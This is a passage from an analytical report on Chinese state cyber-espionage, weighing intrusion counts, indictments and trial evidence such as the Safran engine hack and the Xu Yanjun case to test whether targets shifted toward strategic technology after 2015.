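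i-Soon designed these tools for email and personal information, so they are only indirect evidence about engineering files. The problem is also getting easier to solve. HarfangLab's own analysts used machine translation and language models to read the leaked Chinese documents, which they said would once have been very difficult. Chinese analysts can do the same with English ones. But a tool that finds and translates a drawing does not supply the machines or the experience to make the part.

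Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made the strongest version of this argument in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They compared two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched the Dreadnought, the British battleship that had made earlier designs obsolete. China had much more trouble matching the F-22, an American stealth fighter, with its own J-20, even though hacking and other sources gave it far more information about foreign designs than Germany had about British ships.

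Their explanation is that weapons have become much more complex. A modern fighter has so many parts, and so much software connecting them, that a small error can cause a failure elsewhere. An imitator has to solve many of the same problems as the original designers, which takes laboratories, test facilities and specialised suppliers. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit: people learn it through practice and cannot easily write it down. It belongs to teams that have worked together for years, and a hacker cannot copy it from a server. In the Dreadnought era, by contrast, a country with good shipyards and steelworks already had much of what it needed.

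However, a stealth fighter is among the hardest things to copy, so the argument may apply less to a solar panel or a medical device. China has also made progress on the J-20, which originally flew with Russian engines but by 2021 was appearing in public with Chinese ones. This suggests that complexity can delay an imitator for years without stopping it. It is unclear how much the stolen information helped, because China also spent heavily on its own engine research.

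The best statistical evidence on the value of industrial espionage comes from East Germany, and it contradicts the strongest form of the absorption argument. The Stasi's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the information its informants sent from the West. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), the economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson sorted the information from 1970 to 1989 by industrial sector and compared it with the gap in total factor productivity between East and West Germany. Total factor productivity measures how much an industry produces with a given amount of labour and capital.

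East Germany later caught up with West Germany more, or fell behind less, in sectors that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the average productivity gap would have been about six percentage points larger by the end of the Cold War without the espionage. A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and the effect was greatest in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West German level.

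Spies may have concentrated on industries in which the state was investing anyway, and those industries might have improved without any stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson got similar results with many specifications, including ones that accounted for other ways technology could have reached East Germany, but they could not run an experiment.

East German spies also had advantages that Chinese hackers lack. They shared a language with their targets, and many had sources inside Western companies who could choose the most useful documents. But the Chinese state can offer stolen designs to a far larger and more capable industry than East Germany had.

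The two findings are compatible. East Germany gained from espionage but remained far less productive than West Germany. A stolen document can save an engineer months of work on a component even if the country could never build the whole machine from it. Gilli and Gilli were explaining why China had not matched the most advanced American weapons, which is a much higher standard than raising average productivity.

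The argument is also weaker for some parts of AI than for others, and weakest for model weights, because the file is already the finished product. A thief with enough suitable chips could run a stolen model without a factory, a supply chain or the original team. The thief would get nearly all of the model's abilities, but not the knowledge needed to build its successor.

Training code and research notes are closer to engineering drawings. Someone has to adapt the code to different computers and data, and much of what a laboratory knows comes from failed experiments that staff may never have written up. A company that already trains large models can use this material much more easily than one starting from nothing. If the East German pattern holds for AI, the strongest Chinese laboratories would gain the most from theft, and a few well-chosen documents could be more useful than terabytes of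 files.

Conventional software falls between the two. A copied program runs, but a company that wants to repair or extend millions of lines of code has to understand how its developers built it. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies almost fully to chips, because a chip design is useless without a factory that can make it, and the factory's machines are also very hard to copy.

Stolen AI also becomes outdated quickly, because developers replace their best models within months, whereas a jet-engine design may remain useful for decades. A thief would have to use the model immediately or keep access to the laboratory's network and steal the next one.

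These arguments concern who benefits from a theft, and they give little reason to doubt that the targets have changed. An intelligence service can spend years collecting material its country's factories never use, particularly if its officers earn promotion for what they collect. Eventually, though, companies that repeatedly failed to use stolen files would probably stop asking for them.

### China's denials and its accusations against the United States

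China's government rejects the accusations altogether. After the QTFY announcement, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington said the United States used cybersecurity to "smear or discredit China". According to Vicens and Satter, the spokesperson also accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to justify discrimination against Chinese companies. After the i-Soon leak, a government spokesperson said that China had "no links" to the activities in the reports and that it prosecuted all forms of cyberattack, according to a Le Monde report that HarfangLab cites.

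The complaint about American motives has some merit. The United States has used findings about hacking to justify tariffs and sanctions, and American officials make mistakes, as the QTFY correction showed. But that correction reduced the number of confirmed victims and left in place the claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group had attacked them.

The denial about i-Soon is harder to accept. The company was a certified supplier to the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau, and its website listed public security bureaus around the country as customers. The leaked contract records suggest that its work for them went beyond legal services such as testing the police's own networks. They include purchases of email accounts and a category called "Overseas Data Inquiry", which the BfV thinks probably refers to hacking abroad.

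China makes detailed accusations of its own. In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which is known for aerospace and defence research. Their investigators said the intruders had used 41 tools, many of which matched NSA software that a group called the Shadow Brokers had published in 2016 and 2017. The intruders also kept American office hours and took American public holidays off.

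Western security firms use the same sorts of clues to identify Chinese hackers, so a reader who accepts them as evidence against China should also take them seriously as evidence against the United States. These clues can mislead in either case. Anyone could have reused the NSA's tools after the Shadow Brokers published them, and a careful impostor can work another country's office hours. Readers outside China also have to rely on investigators who answer to the Chinese government or depend on its goodwill.

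The accusation is nevertheless plausible. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported this in 2014. A university that does military research would be an obvious target for the same agency.

American officials say that they spy for national security and do not pass foreign companies' secrets to American firms. The distinction is real, and both governments accepted a version of it in their 2015 pledge, but applying it requires knowing what happens to the stolen information, which outsiders can rarely see. An intrusion at an aerospace university would look much the same to its victims whether the intruders wanted to assess a rival's weapons or copy its technology. Investigators who find Chinese hackers in an American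 research laboratory face the same uncertainty.

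## Did the targets change after 2015?

The year 2015 is a natural dividing line for testing the claimed shift because China published Made in China 2025 that year and its president promised his American counterpart that it would not hack companies for commercial gain. An ideal test would sort victims by industry in the same way before and after 2015, then compare the two periods. None of the main public counts allows this, because they come from different organisations, cover different things and often include only one of the two periods.

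### The victims of Unit 61398

The best baseline is the *APT1 Report* (2013) by the American security firm Mandiant, which identified a group it called APT1 as the PLA's Unit 61398. Mandiant had found the group in the networks of 141 organisations since 2006, 115 of them in the United States. The victims came from 20 industries. Information technology and aerospace topped the list, but it also included construction, mining, law firms, media companies, and food and agriculture. In January 2011 alone, the group broke into the networks of 17 new victims in ten industries.

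The hackers took designs and test results, but also merger plans, negotiating positions and executives' emails. Mandiant concluded that the group "does not target industries systematically" and more likely stole from a huge range of them all the time. It had no direct evidence of who received the files. Its one example of a possible benefit had little to do with technology. China reportedly negotiated a double-digit price cut on one of its major commodities with a company while the hackers were reading its executives' emails. Mandiant accepted that this might be a coincidence.

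The same report also linked the victims to Beijing's plans. China's 12th Five-Year Plan, for 2011 to 2015, named seven "strategic emerging industries", and Mandiant had seen the group target at least four of them. The report came out in 2013, two years before Made in China 2025. If the targets already matched the plans then, a similar match today is not evidence that they changed.

The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, accepted much of Mandiant's evidence but called the link to the plan a spurious correlation. It argued that hackers working from the plan's list of seven industries could easily have attacked all seven, but three were missing from Mandiant's list of victims, and the hackers had also attacked many industries outside the plan. The three missing industries are weak evidence against the link, because Mandiant saw only some of the group's victims and the PLA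 may have given those industries to another unit. The many victims outside the plan are harder to explain if the plan set the targets.

### What the two presidents promised

On 16 September 2015 Barack Obama said his administration regarded alleged Chinese theft of trade secrets as "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service. Nine days later he and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015).

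Intellectual property here included trade secrets and other confidential business information, such as turbine drawings and bid prices. The promise did not cover spying on governments and armed forces, stealing personal records for intelligence purposes, paying an employee to carry files out of the building, or hacking by private hackers whom the government had not knowingly supported. The two sides agreed to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime twice a year and to set up a hotline, but the agreement included no penalty for breaking the promise and no way to check compliance.

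The condition about intent makes it harder to test whether the targets shifted. A government that wanted to keep hacking companies without openly breaking its promise could concentrate on technology with a military use. Its targets would then look more strategic after 2015 even if no industrial plan had influenced them. Investigators would also struggle to tell whether it had kept the promise. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the most detailed study of Chinese hacking around the time of the agreement, gives the example of navigation technology, which could serve military, security or economic ends. FireEye said it could not tell which without knowing how the thieves used the data.

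### The fall in intrusions

FireEye, which by then owned Mandiant, counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Of the break-ins, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries. The monthly number fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to a news report that China Watch Canada reposted as *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years, and quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

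But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Another drop came just before Xi's visit to Washington, and FireEye thought the hackers might have been trying to avoid embarrassing their president.

American pressure fits the timing better. The United States charged the Unit 61398 officers in May 2014. Three months later it charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, over the theft of military aircraft designs. By September 2015 newspapers were reporting that the United States was preparing sanctions.

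Changes inside China probably contributed too. Xi was running an anti-corruption campaign that targeted, among others, officers who used state resources for their own profit, and he was bringing the PLA's scattered hacking units under tighter control. The Strategic Support Force, which took over those units, was created on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the fall, but the anti-corruption campaign began early enough to have done so.

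Some of the fall may also reflect limits on what FireEye could detect. Investigators recognise a group partly by its tools, and FireEye describes one group that replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014. A group that changed all its tools at once might have dropped out of the count while continuing to hack.

Other hackers switched to targets in different countries. One group that had broken into several American organisations up to 2014 was attacking targets in Taiwan, India and Japan by 2015. Kurt Baumgartner, a researcher at the Russian security firm Kaspersky, described a flurry of spying since late 2015 on Russian government agencies and technology firms, and on targets in India, Japan and South Korea, according to NDTV's *Chinese economic cyber espionage plummets in the US*. FireEye acknowledged that what it could see in each region depended on its customers,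 so it may have missed some of this activity.

FireEye's counting method could also have exaggerated the fall. It counted the break-ins that were "active" each month, so one that lasted a year would presumably be counted 12 times. Unit 61398 had stayed in its victims' networks for 356 days on average. If companies learned to find intruders sooner, the monthly figure would drop even if hackers broke in just as often.

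FireEye attributed the decline to Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and treated the presidents' agreement as one event in a longer process. That seems reasonable, but nobody can confidently tell from this data how much each factor contributed.

The fall is also a change in volume, not necessarily in targets. FireEye described the remaining threat as "more focused", but it did not break down its 262 cases by industry, so readers cannot compare the victims of 2013 with those of 2016. The corporate victims it describes from the months after the agreement include chip companies, an aerospace company and firms with navigation software, but also a healthcare organisation, a logistics company and a media company. One group kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016 without changing its tools. FireEye saw no evidence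 of a coordinated shift in how the groups behaved.

### Counts since the agreement

The longest public list comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank, which has collected 224 reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000. The list includes traditional spying as well as hacking, which makes up 46% of the cases. Among cases in which CSIS could identify the actor and the purpose, 54% targeted commercial technology, 29% military technology, and 17% information about civilian agencies or politicians. Chinese soldiers or officials were directly involved in 49%, private Chinese citizens in 41%, and people of other nationalities in 10%.

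CSIS believes the targets changed. It says commercial motives were once often as important as strategic ones, and that Xi redirected intelligence collection towards long-term goals soon after taking power in late 2012. That would put the shift before both Made in China 2025 and the presidents' agreement. But the published percentages combine all the years since 2000, so we cannot tell from them whether the mix of targets changed.

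The number of reported cases dropped sharply after the agreement but recovered within a year, according to CSIS. This supports FireEye's finding of a fall but suggests that it did not last. The dates are rough, though, because many mark a criminal charge or a published report rather than the theft itself.

The list also counts large and small events equally. CSIS enters Unit 61398's attacks on 115 American organisations as one case, the same as an employee passing confidential information from Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler manufacturer, to a Chinese competitor. CSIS lists a campaign against 23 gas pipeline companies twice, under June 2012 and February 2013.

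An earlier edition, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), had 152 cases, with private Chinese citizens at 30% and military or government employees at 45%. The later figures of 41% and 49% are not reliable evidence of a trend. If the percentages apply to the full lists, these two groups grew by about 88 cases while the whole list grew by only 72. CSIS must have reclassified some older cases or calculated the shares from a different subset.

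According to the security firm CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report*, which has the most recent figures, intrusions by China-linked groups rose by 38% in 2025. Attacks on logistics companies rose by 85%, on telecoms companies by 30% and on financial services by 20%. Logistics therefore made up a larger share of the total than in 2024, while telecoms and finance made up smaller shares.

These figures are mixed evidence of a shift toward technology. CrowdStrike also gives a combined increase of 34%, slightly less than the overall rise, for a group of sectors that includes technology, universities, telecoms, law firms, government and critical infrastructure. Attacks on technology companies may have grown much faster than the rest of the group, but the combined figure would hide this. The largest increase was in logistics, which is not one of the ten sectors in Made in China 2025. Information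 about shipping and supply routes would be useful to a military planner, and Lin associates the PLA's hacking with logistics, so this increase may reflect preparation for a conflict more than industrial policy.

The figures for 2024 were also mixed. CrowdStrike (2025) reported a 150% rise in China-linked activity, with increases of up to 300% in financial services, media, manufacturing and industrial companies. Attacks on manufacturers fit China's industrial plans well, but attacks on banks and media companies do not. Government was still among the three sectors that China-linked groups attacked most often, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

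Together, the two increases mean that CrowdStrike saw about three and a half times as much Chinese activity in 2025 as in 2023. But the percentages are hard to interpret because few of the underlying counts are available. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Cyber Espionage Jumps 150%, CrowdStrike Finds* reports that the company blocked more than 330 Chinese intrusion attempts, less than one a day across all industries. In a sector with 20 attempts, 17 more would be an 85% increase.

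CrowdStrike nevertheless concludes that the targeting matches the priorities of the 14th Five-Year Plan. One group it mentions in this context attacked logistics, government, finance, energy, shipping, technology and biomedical organisations in ten countries. By that standard, almost any large campaign would seem to match. Adam Meyers, the company's head of intelligence, had already called an earlier plan "effectively a road-map of everything China was going to target", according to CIO's *China's next five-year plan offers preview of cybersecurity targets*.

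### What distorts the counts

Mandiant found that Unit 61398 broke into more organisations each year, but warned in a footnote that the increase might reflect Mandiant's own growth and victims' greater awareness. *Command & Control* (2014), a review of research on how hackers control the computers they have broken into, criticised another Mandiant report for omitting the number of incidents behind its percentages. Readers also could not tell whether Mandiant's clients were typical victims. Only 37% of the victims in that report had discovered the intrusion themselves. Outsiders such as police, customers and security firms had told the rest, so the figures also depended on whom those outsiders chose to warn.

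Firms then choose which cases to publish. In *A tale of two cybers*, the political scientists Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay examined 629 reports from security firms and 71 from independent research centres, published between 2009 and 2018. They argue that firms use public reports largely as advertising, and therefore prefer to cover cases with unusual techniques and victims who resemble wealthy customers. Only 82 of the firms' reports, or 13%, discussed attacks on civil society, and 22 focused on them, according to iGuRu (2020).

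This bias could be mistaken for a shift in targets. The i-Soon files showed that a contractor did a lot of work against dissidents and ethnic minorities, who rarely buy expensive security services. If security firms leave out most of these victims, technology companies' share of reported victims will be too large. That share will also grow if those companies spend more on security, even if the hackers' interests stay the same.

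Companies' silence has the opposite effect because it hides industrial thefts. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected 164 publicly known attempts by hackers and insiders to steal American companies' business secrets for foreign beneficiaries between 1995 and 2024. They attribute 79% to China. They could identify the victim in only 130 cases, partly because courts often conceal its name. They also found that executives rarely mentioned a theft to investors afterward, even once the case was public. One explanation they suggest is that companies want to protect shareholders' confidence.

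Counts that draw on court cases also depend on prosecutors' priorities. Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act in 1996 largely out of concern about France, according to Kao and Tadepalli. People of Chinese descent made up 17% of defendants under the act from 1997 to 2008 and 52% from 2009 to 2015. Part of the increase may reflect more Chinese espionage, but the researchers also cite evidence that prosecutions are biased against ethnically Chinese defendants. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, gave priority to thefts that benefited China and also produced charges over undisclosed foreign ties. Prosecutions could therefore rise after 2018 even if what China was stealing had not changed.

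Finally, how victims are assigned to industries can change the result. Mandiant used a business directory but also considered what the hackers had taken. Kao and Tadepalli used the industry in which the company made most of its sales. If hackers stole aircraft drawings from a consulting firm, Mandiant might have counted an aerospace victim, while Kao and Tadepalli would have counted a consultancy. Mandiant's approach better reflects what the hackers wanted, but it leaves more room for judgment, so an analyst who expects to find strategic technology may find more of it.

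### How many matches chance would produce

Even with perfect data, a match between victims and plans would mean little without an estimate of how many matches to expect by chance. For example, if a plan covered so much of the economy that 60% of likely victims belonged to one of its sectors, hackers who had never heard of the plan would still produce about 60 matches in 100 break-ins.

The number of matches would vary from one set of 100 break-ins to the next. The standard deviation, which measures this variation, is √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) for *n* independent break-ins that each have a chance *p* of a match. Here it is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. Finding 70 matches would be 10 more than the expected 60, or about two standard deviations above it. Chance alone would produce 70 or more matches about one time in 40, so this result would be some evidence, but not strong evidence, that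 the hackers favoured the plan's sectors.

Now suppose that only 2% of likely victims work on some narrow technology, such as one type of chipmaking machine, and that 30 of the 100 break-ins hit those companies. Chance would produce about two, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so 30 is 20 standard deviations above the expected number.

The narrow match also survives mistakes about the starting percentage, which in practice nobody knows exactly:

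| Share of likely victims in the category | Matches expected in 100 | Matches found | Standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad plan, 60% | 60 | 70 | 2.0 |
| Broad plan, 65% | 65 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Narrow technology, 2% | 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Narrow technology, 10% | 10 | 30 | 6.7 |

An error of five percentage points removes most of the evidence from the broad match, but the result for the narrow technology would still be very strong if an analyst had underestimated its share fivefold.

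The calculation assumes that each break-in is independent, which is often wrong. Hackers who exploit one flaw in one product may hit dozens of similar companies. If the 100 victims came from 20 campaigns, each against five companies in the same sector, the 70 matches would be less than one standard deviation above chance.

Showing a change over time is even harder, because chance affects both periods. If 60 of 100 victims matched a plan's sectors before 2015 and 70 of 100 did afterwards, the difference would be only about 1.5 standard deviations.

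Kao and Tadepalli are among the few to compare targeted industries with all industries. They found that 88% of targeted industries were dual-use, meaning that their products had both civilian and military applications, compared with 47% of all industries. Semiconductors were the most frequent target. In more than half the cases, the victim was among the three largest listed companies in its narrowly defined industry. This suggests that the thieves chose particular companies rather than searching at random, although large companies may also be more likely to detect and report a theft.

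This comparison is better evidence of a preference for strategic technology than any list of sectors. But the data include thefts by insiders and by other countries, so the result is not specific to Chinese hackers. Dual-use industries also tend to do a lot of research, which would attract thieves with no interest in weapons. And the comparison covers 1995 to 2024 as a whole, so the preference may have existed since 1995. Dividing the cases at 2015 would test for a shift more directly, but there may be too few of them. Even if the 129 Chinese cases were split evenly between the two periods, an increase from 60% to 70% in the share involving strategic technology could easily be due to chance.

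## Aircraft engines and medical research in the indictments

Unlike most counts of victims, a criminal case can show what the hackers wanted, especially if it reaches trial and prosecutors have to produce messages and witnesses. Some of the most detailed cases of Chinese espionage concern aircraft engines and medical research.

Court documents vary in how well they establish facts. A grand jury approves an indictment after hearing only the prosecution's evidence. At trial, prosecutors must prove the elements of each crime beyond reasonable doubt, but jurors usually also hear claims they don't have to decide. At sentencing, a judge can accept further facts on a lower standard of proof.

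### The engine and the Suzhou office

In December 2009 the Chinese state company Comac chose an engine from CFM International for its C919 airliner. CFM is a joint venture between the American company General Electric (GE) and the French manufacturer Safran. The engine, now called LEAP, is a turbofan, a jet engine whose large front fan produces most of its thrust.

The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018), a San Diego grand jury indictment, gives the fullest account of the hacking that followed. It does not name the engine or most of the companies, but Free Malaysia Today's *US charges Chinese intelligence officers for jet engine data hack* (2018) noted that its description of a French firm developing a turbofan with an American partner pointed to Safran and the LEAP engine.

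The indictment charges ten people over intrusions between January 2010 and May 2015. Two, Zha Rong and Chai Meng, were officers of the MSS's Jiangsu department. Six were hackers, and two worked at Safran's office in Suzhou, a city in Jiangsu. The grand jury listed 13 companies as victims. Nine made aerospace products, and the grand jury specifically connected four of those with the engine: Safran and three parts suppliers, in Massachusetts, Arizona and Oregon.

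Some of the other victims were useful mainly as a way to reach further targets. The hackers put malicious code on the website of Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine maker in Los Angeles, to infect visitors' computers. They broke into an Australian company that registers web addresses to redirect the addresses of a technology company in San Diego. In a count of victims by industry, the Australian company would appear as a target in its own right.

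The hackers had help from inside Safran. According to the indictment, a Jiangsu intelligence officer met Tian Xi, a product manager in the Suzhou office, at a restaurant in mid-November 2013. Later that month the officer offered to bring Tian "the horse", meaning a Trojan horse, a program that secretly gives an outsider access to a computer. He also asked Tian to take the visiting Frenchmen out to dinner so that the officer could pretend to run into them. In December he asked Tian three times whether the horse was in place.

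On 25 January 2014 Tian allegedly used a USB drive to infect a company laptop with the Sakula malware, and texted the officer, "The horse was planted this morning." The officer told Chai, who coordinated the hackers, that he had briefed Zha.

The other employee, Gu Gen, managed the office's computer systems and their security. In February the infected laptop contacted a web address that the hackers controlled. American law enforcement noticed and alerted French officials, and the company asked Gu to investigate. The intelligence officer passed the address to Chai and asked whether it belonged to his team. A few hours later, someone in the group deleted the address.

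These messages are unusually direct evidence that a provincial bureau supervised the operation, although prosecutors have not had to prove them against the ten defendants. None of the ten had been arrested by November 2021, according to Space War's *US court convicts Chinese intelligence agent of economic espionage*. Fortune (2018) reported that China's foreign ministry called the charges "purely groundless and fabricated".

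There is less evidence of what the hackers took. The indictment describes an infection at Safran and signals from the infected laptop, but no stolen files. The allegations about the suppliers are stronger. In December 2012 one hacker, Liu Chunliang, gave another a login for the Arizona company's server and instructions for packing up its data without attracting attention. Two months later, somebody used that login to compress a file of confidential data. The hackers allegedly infected the Oregon supplier in September 2014, through a web address belonging to Safran, and took commercial data from it until the following May. The supplier then found and removed the malware, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*. Neither document identifies the files, which could have been anything from drawings to price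 lists.

To explain the purpose of the hacking, the grand jury alleged that Chinese organisations could use the data to build the same or a similar engine without paying most of the development costs. It also alleged that a Chinese state-owned aerospace company was working on a comparable engine at the time, but not that the company had asked for the data or received it. The charges were all hacking offences, so a conviction would not have required proof that the hackers meant to benefit the Chinese government.

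One of the charges also complicates attribution. Zhang Zhang-Gui, a hacker in the group, allegedly gave the group's malware to a friend, Li Xiao, who used it to break into the San Diego technology company for his own ends. The bureau's hackers were attacking the same company, so an investigator who recognised the malware there could easily have blamed the MSS for all the intrusions.

### What the jury decided about Xu Yanjun

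Xu Yanjun is the only Jiangsu officer to have stood trial over the aerospace operations. He was a deputy division director who specialised in obtaining foreign military and commercial aviation technology. Belgian police arrested him in April 2018 at the FBI's request, and a jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets.

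The appeals court's judgment in *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024) gives the best account of the evidence. From 2013, Xu and his colleagues invited foreign aviation engineers to give talks in China, paying their travel costs and a fee. Xu usually posed as an official of a provincial science association. While the guests were at dinner, he and other officers hacked or copied the computers in their hotel rooms, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

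Xu worked with Chinese aviation experts from state-owned companies and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Before a foreign engineer visited, these experts met Xu to discuss the technology he wanted. They talked to the engineer during the visit, and afterwards judged the value of what they had learned and what to ask for next. This process, described in evidence from a criminal trial, resembles the "feedback loop" in the Section 301 report.

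However, Davis writes that the experts met Xu "to learn about the desired technology", which leaves open who had chosen it. James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, testified for the prosecution that a list Xu had emailed to an American engineer was consistent with the requirements that technical experts pass to an intelligence service. This is an informed opinion about how such lists usually arise, but it does not identify the person or company behind this one.

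The engineer was David Zheng, who worked on composite fan blades at GE. Their light, durable material reduces an engine's weight, and prosecutors said no other company had managed to duplicate GE's fan module. A US defence official testified that China had been trying to copy the technology since at least 2015, according to WCPO's *Prosecutors tie alleged spymaster Yangun Xu to malware attack*.

Zheng accepted an invitation to speak at the Nanjing university in 2017. Before leaving, he downloaded five proprietary GE training documents without permission, and he received $3,500 in China. The FBI questioned him that November, and he agreed to cooperate. With GE's help, investigators had Zheng send Xu a two-page document marked as proprietary. Xu asked for a list of all the files on Zheng's work computer, then asked him to bring the computer to Europe. When the police arrested Xu in Belgium,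 he had blank memory cards, an empty hard drive and $7,000 in envelopes. They also recovered a photograph of handwritten questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades.

The jury rejected Xu's argument that he had wanted only public information, and found that Xu, an MSS officer, had tried to steal a specific technology for the benefit of the Chinese state. The verdict on GE is probably the strongest evidence in any public case that Chinese intelligence pursued a technology China could not make. But it does not prove hacking, because Xu tried to get the technology by recruiting an employee. The presidents' 2015 promise also did not cover recruitment.

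The verdict is less informative about the Safran hack. Frédéric Hascoet, a Safran project manager, testified that his laptop caught a virus during a visit to China in January 2014, while he was overseeing a joint venture that assembled engine parts. Prosecutors said Xu had directed the employee who planted it, although the San Diego indictment neither names nor charges that employee. Xu argued on appeal that some jurors might have convicted him of conspiracy over Safran and others over GE. Davis replied that jurors had to agree that a conspiracy existed and that Xu had joined it, but did not have to agree on any particular act. The jury may well have believed the Safran evidence, but the verdict does not show whether it did.

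The trial judge also had to estimate the financial harm Xu intended, because it affected the length of his sentence. The probation office had based its estimate on the cost of developing an engine. The judge instead calculated what GE would lose if a Chinese competitor took 1% of its commercial engine business for one year, about $50 million. The appeals court approved the method, citing evidence that China had made its aviation industry a priority and used the MSS to help it. The figure measures what a successful theft might have cost GE, since no Chinese company had sold an engine with GE's technology.

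Xu received 20 years in prison in November 2022. The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in July 2024, then rejected his arguments again in an amended opinion that August, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024). In November, Biden's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) left the conviction in place but reduced the sentence to the six and a half years Xu had already spent in custody, on condition that he leave the United States. His release was part of an exchange for three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

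### The C919 and its Chinese engine

The argument connecting these thefts to the C919 comes mainly from CrowdStrike, which combined the indictments with its own research in 2019. Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019) reports that CrowdStrike concluded Comac had "likely" asked the MSS to target companies with important engine technology soon after choosing CFM. The first known intrusion, at Capstone, came a month after the deal.

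The timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The San Diego grand jury said the conspiracy began on an unknown day no later than 8 January 2010, so the hackers may have started before Comac signed anything. The grand jury also did not list Capstone among the makers of parts for the turbofan. On 8 January, the hackers created an email account on Capstone's server and used it to test a deceptive message, which looks like preparation for attacks on other companies. The later intrusions at Safran and its suppliers fit the explanation much better.

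CrowdStrike also thought that, almost immediately after the deal, the Chinese government had told Comac and another state company, AVIC, to build a domestic equivalent of the engine, according to Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*. That would explain why the companies needed the technology, but it doesn't show that the government told them to steal it. *China-linked cyberspies Turbine PANDA targeted aerospace firms for years* (Paganini, 2019) quotes CrowdStrike describing the way state companies pass their technology gaps to the intelligence services as "relatively opaque".

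CrowdStrike compared the dimensions and fan blade design of the resulting Chinese engine, the CJ-1000A, with those of the LEAP. Two engines of similar power built for the same airliner would have much in common even without copying. According to My TechDecisions, CrowdStrike acknowledged that it could not show the CJ-1000A was a direct copy, but thought it highly likely that its makers had benefited from the espionage.

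Any benefit has been slow to appear. By December 2026, more than 11 years after the alleged hacking ended, the CJ-1000A had not yet been certified. It had completed most of its certification tests, and industry sources expected approval in 2027 or 2028, according to 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha. Engineers will then have to test the engine on the C919. C919s in service still use the imported CFM engine. This delay fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that complex machines are hard to copy even with good information.

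The engine's long development does not prove that the stolen data was useless, because it might have taken even longer without the data. Its makers also had other help, including many new test facilities and 3D printing for complicated parts. They are aiming for 7% lower fuel consumption than the CFM engine, which a plain copy would not achieve. China still needs its own engine, since the United States temporarily stopped exporting the C919's engines to China in 2025.

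The evidence for the individual links varies widely:

| Link | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese state company wanted to build a comparable engine | Indictment and public engine programme | Alleged in court and publicly documented |
| Jiangsu officers directed hackers against Safran and its suppliers | Messages in the indictment | Alleged |
| Malware infected a Safran laptop | Testimony of its user | Trial evidence, but the jury did not have to decide it |
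| Hackers took data from two suppliers | Indictment | Alleged |
| An MSS officer tried to steal GE's fan-blade technology | Messages, witnesses and items seized at his arrest | Proved at trial |
| Comac asked the MSS for help | Timing of the first intrusions | Inferred |
| The Chinese engine's makers used stolen data | Similarities between the engines | Inferred |

### Two indictments that cover many industries

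Most indictments are less focused. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two alleged members of a group called APT10. The Justice Department said they worked for Huaying Haitai, a company in Tianjin, and acted in association with the MSS's Tianjin bureau. The alleged hacking lasted from 2006 to 2018, so some of it came after the presidents' promise.

IELR Blog's *U.S. Indicts 2 Chinese Hackers Associated with the Chinese Government* (2018) reports that from at least 2014 the group broke into managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computer systems remotely. Providers need powerful accounts on their clients' networks, so a hacker who steals those accounts can enter many companies without breaking into each one. The clients in this case included a bank, a biotechnology company, a mining company and a supplier of car parts. The group's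 campaigns hit at least 45 companies, according to Dark Reading's *US Indicts 2 APT10 Members for Years-Long Hacking Campaign* (2018).

This method makes it hard to infer a priority from the victims. The hackers may have chosen a provider because one of its clients made something they wanted, then looked through the other clients' networks because they had access, or they may have wanted all the clients from the start. To tell the difference, an investigator would have to know which clients' files the hackers copied and how much time they spent on each network. The APT10 charges are good evidence that an MSS bureau's associates stole from companies on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that anyone gave them a list of technologies to steal.

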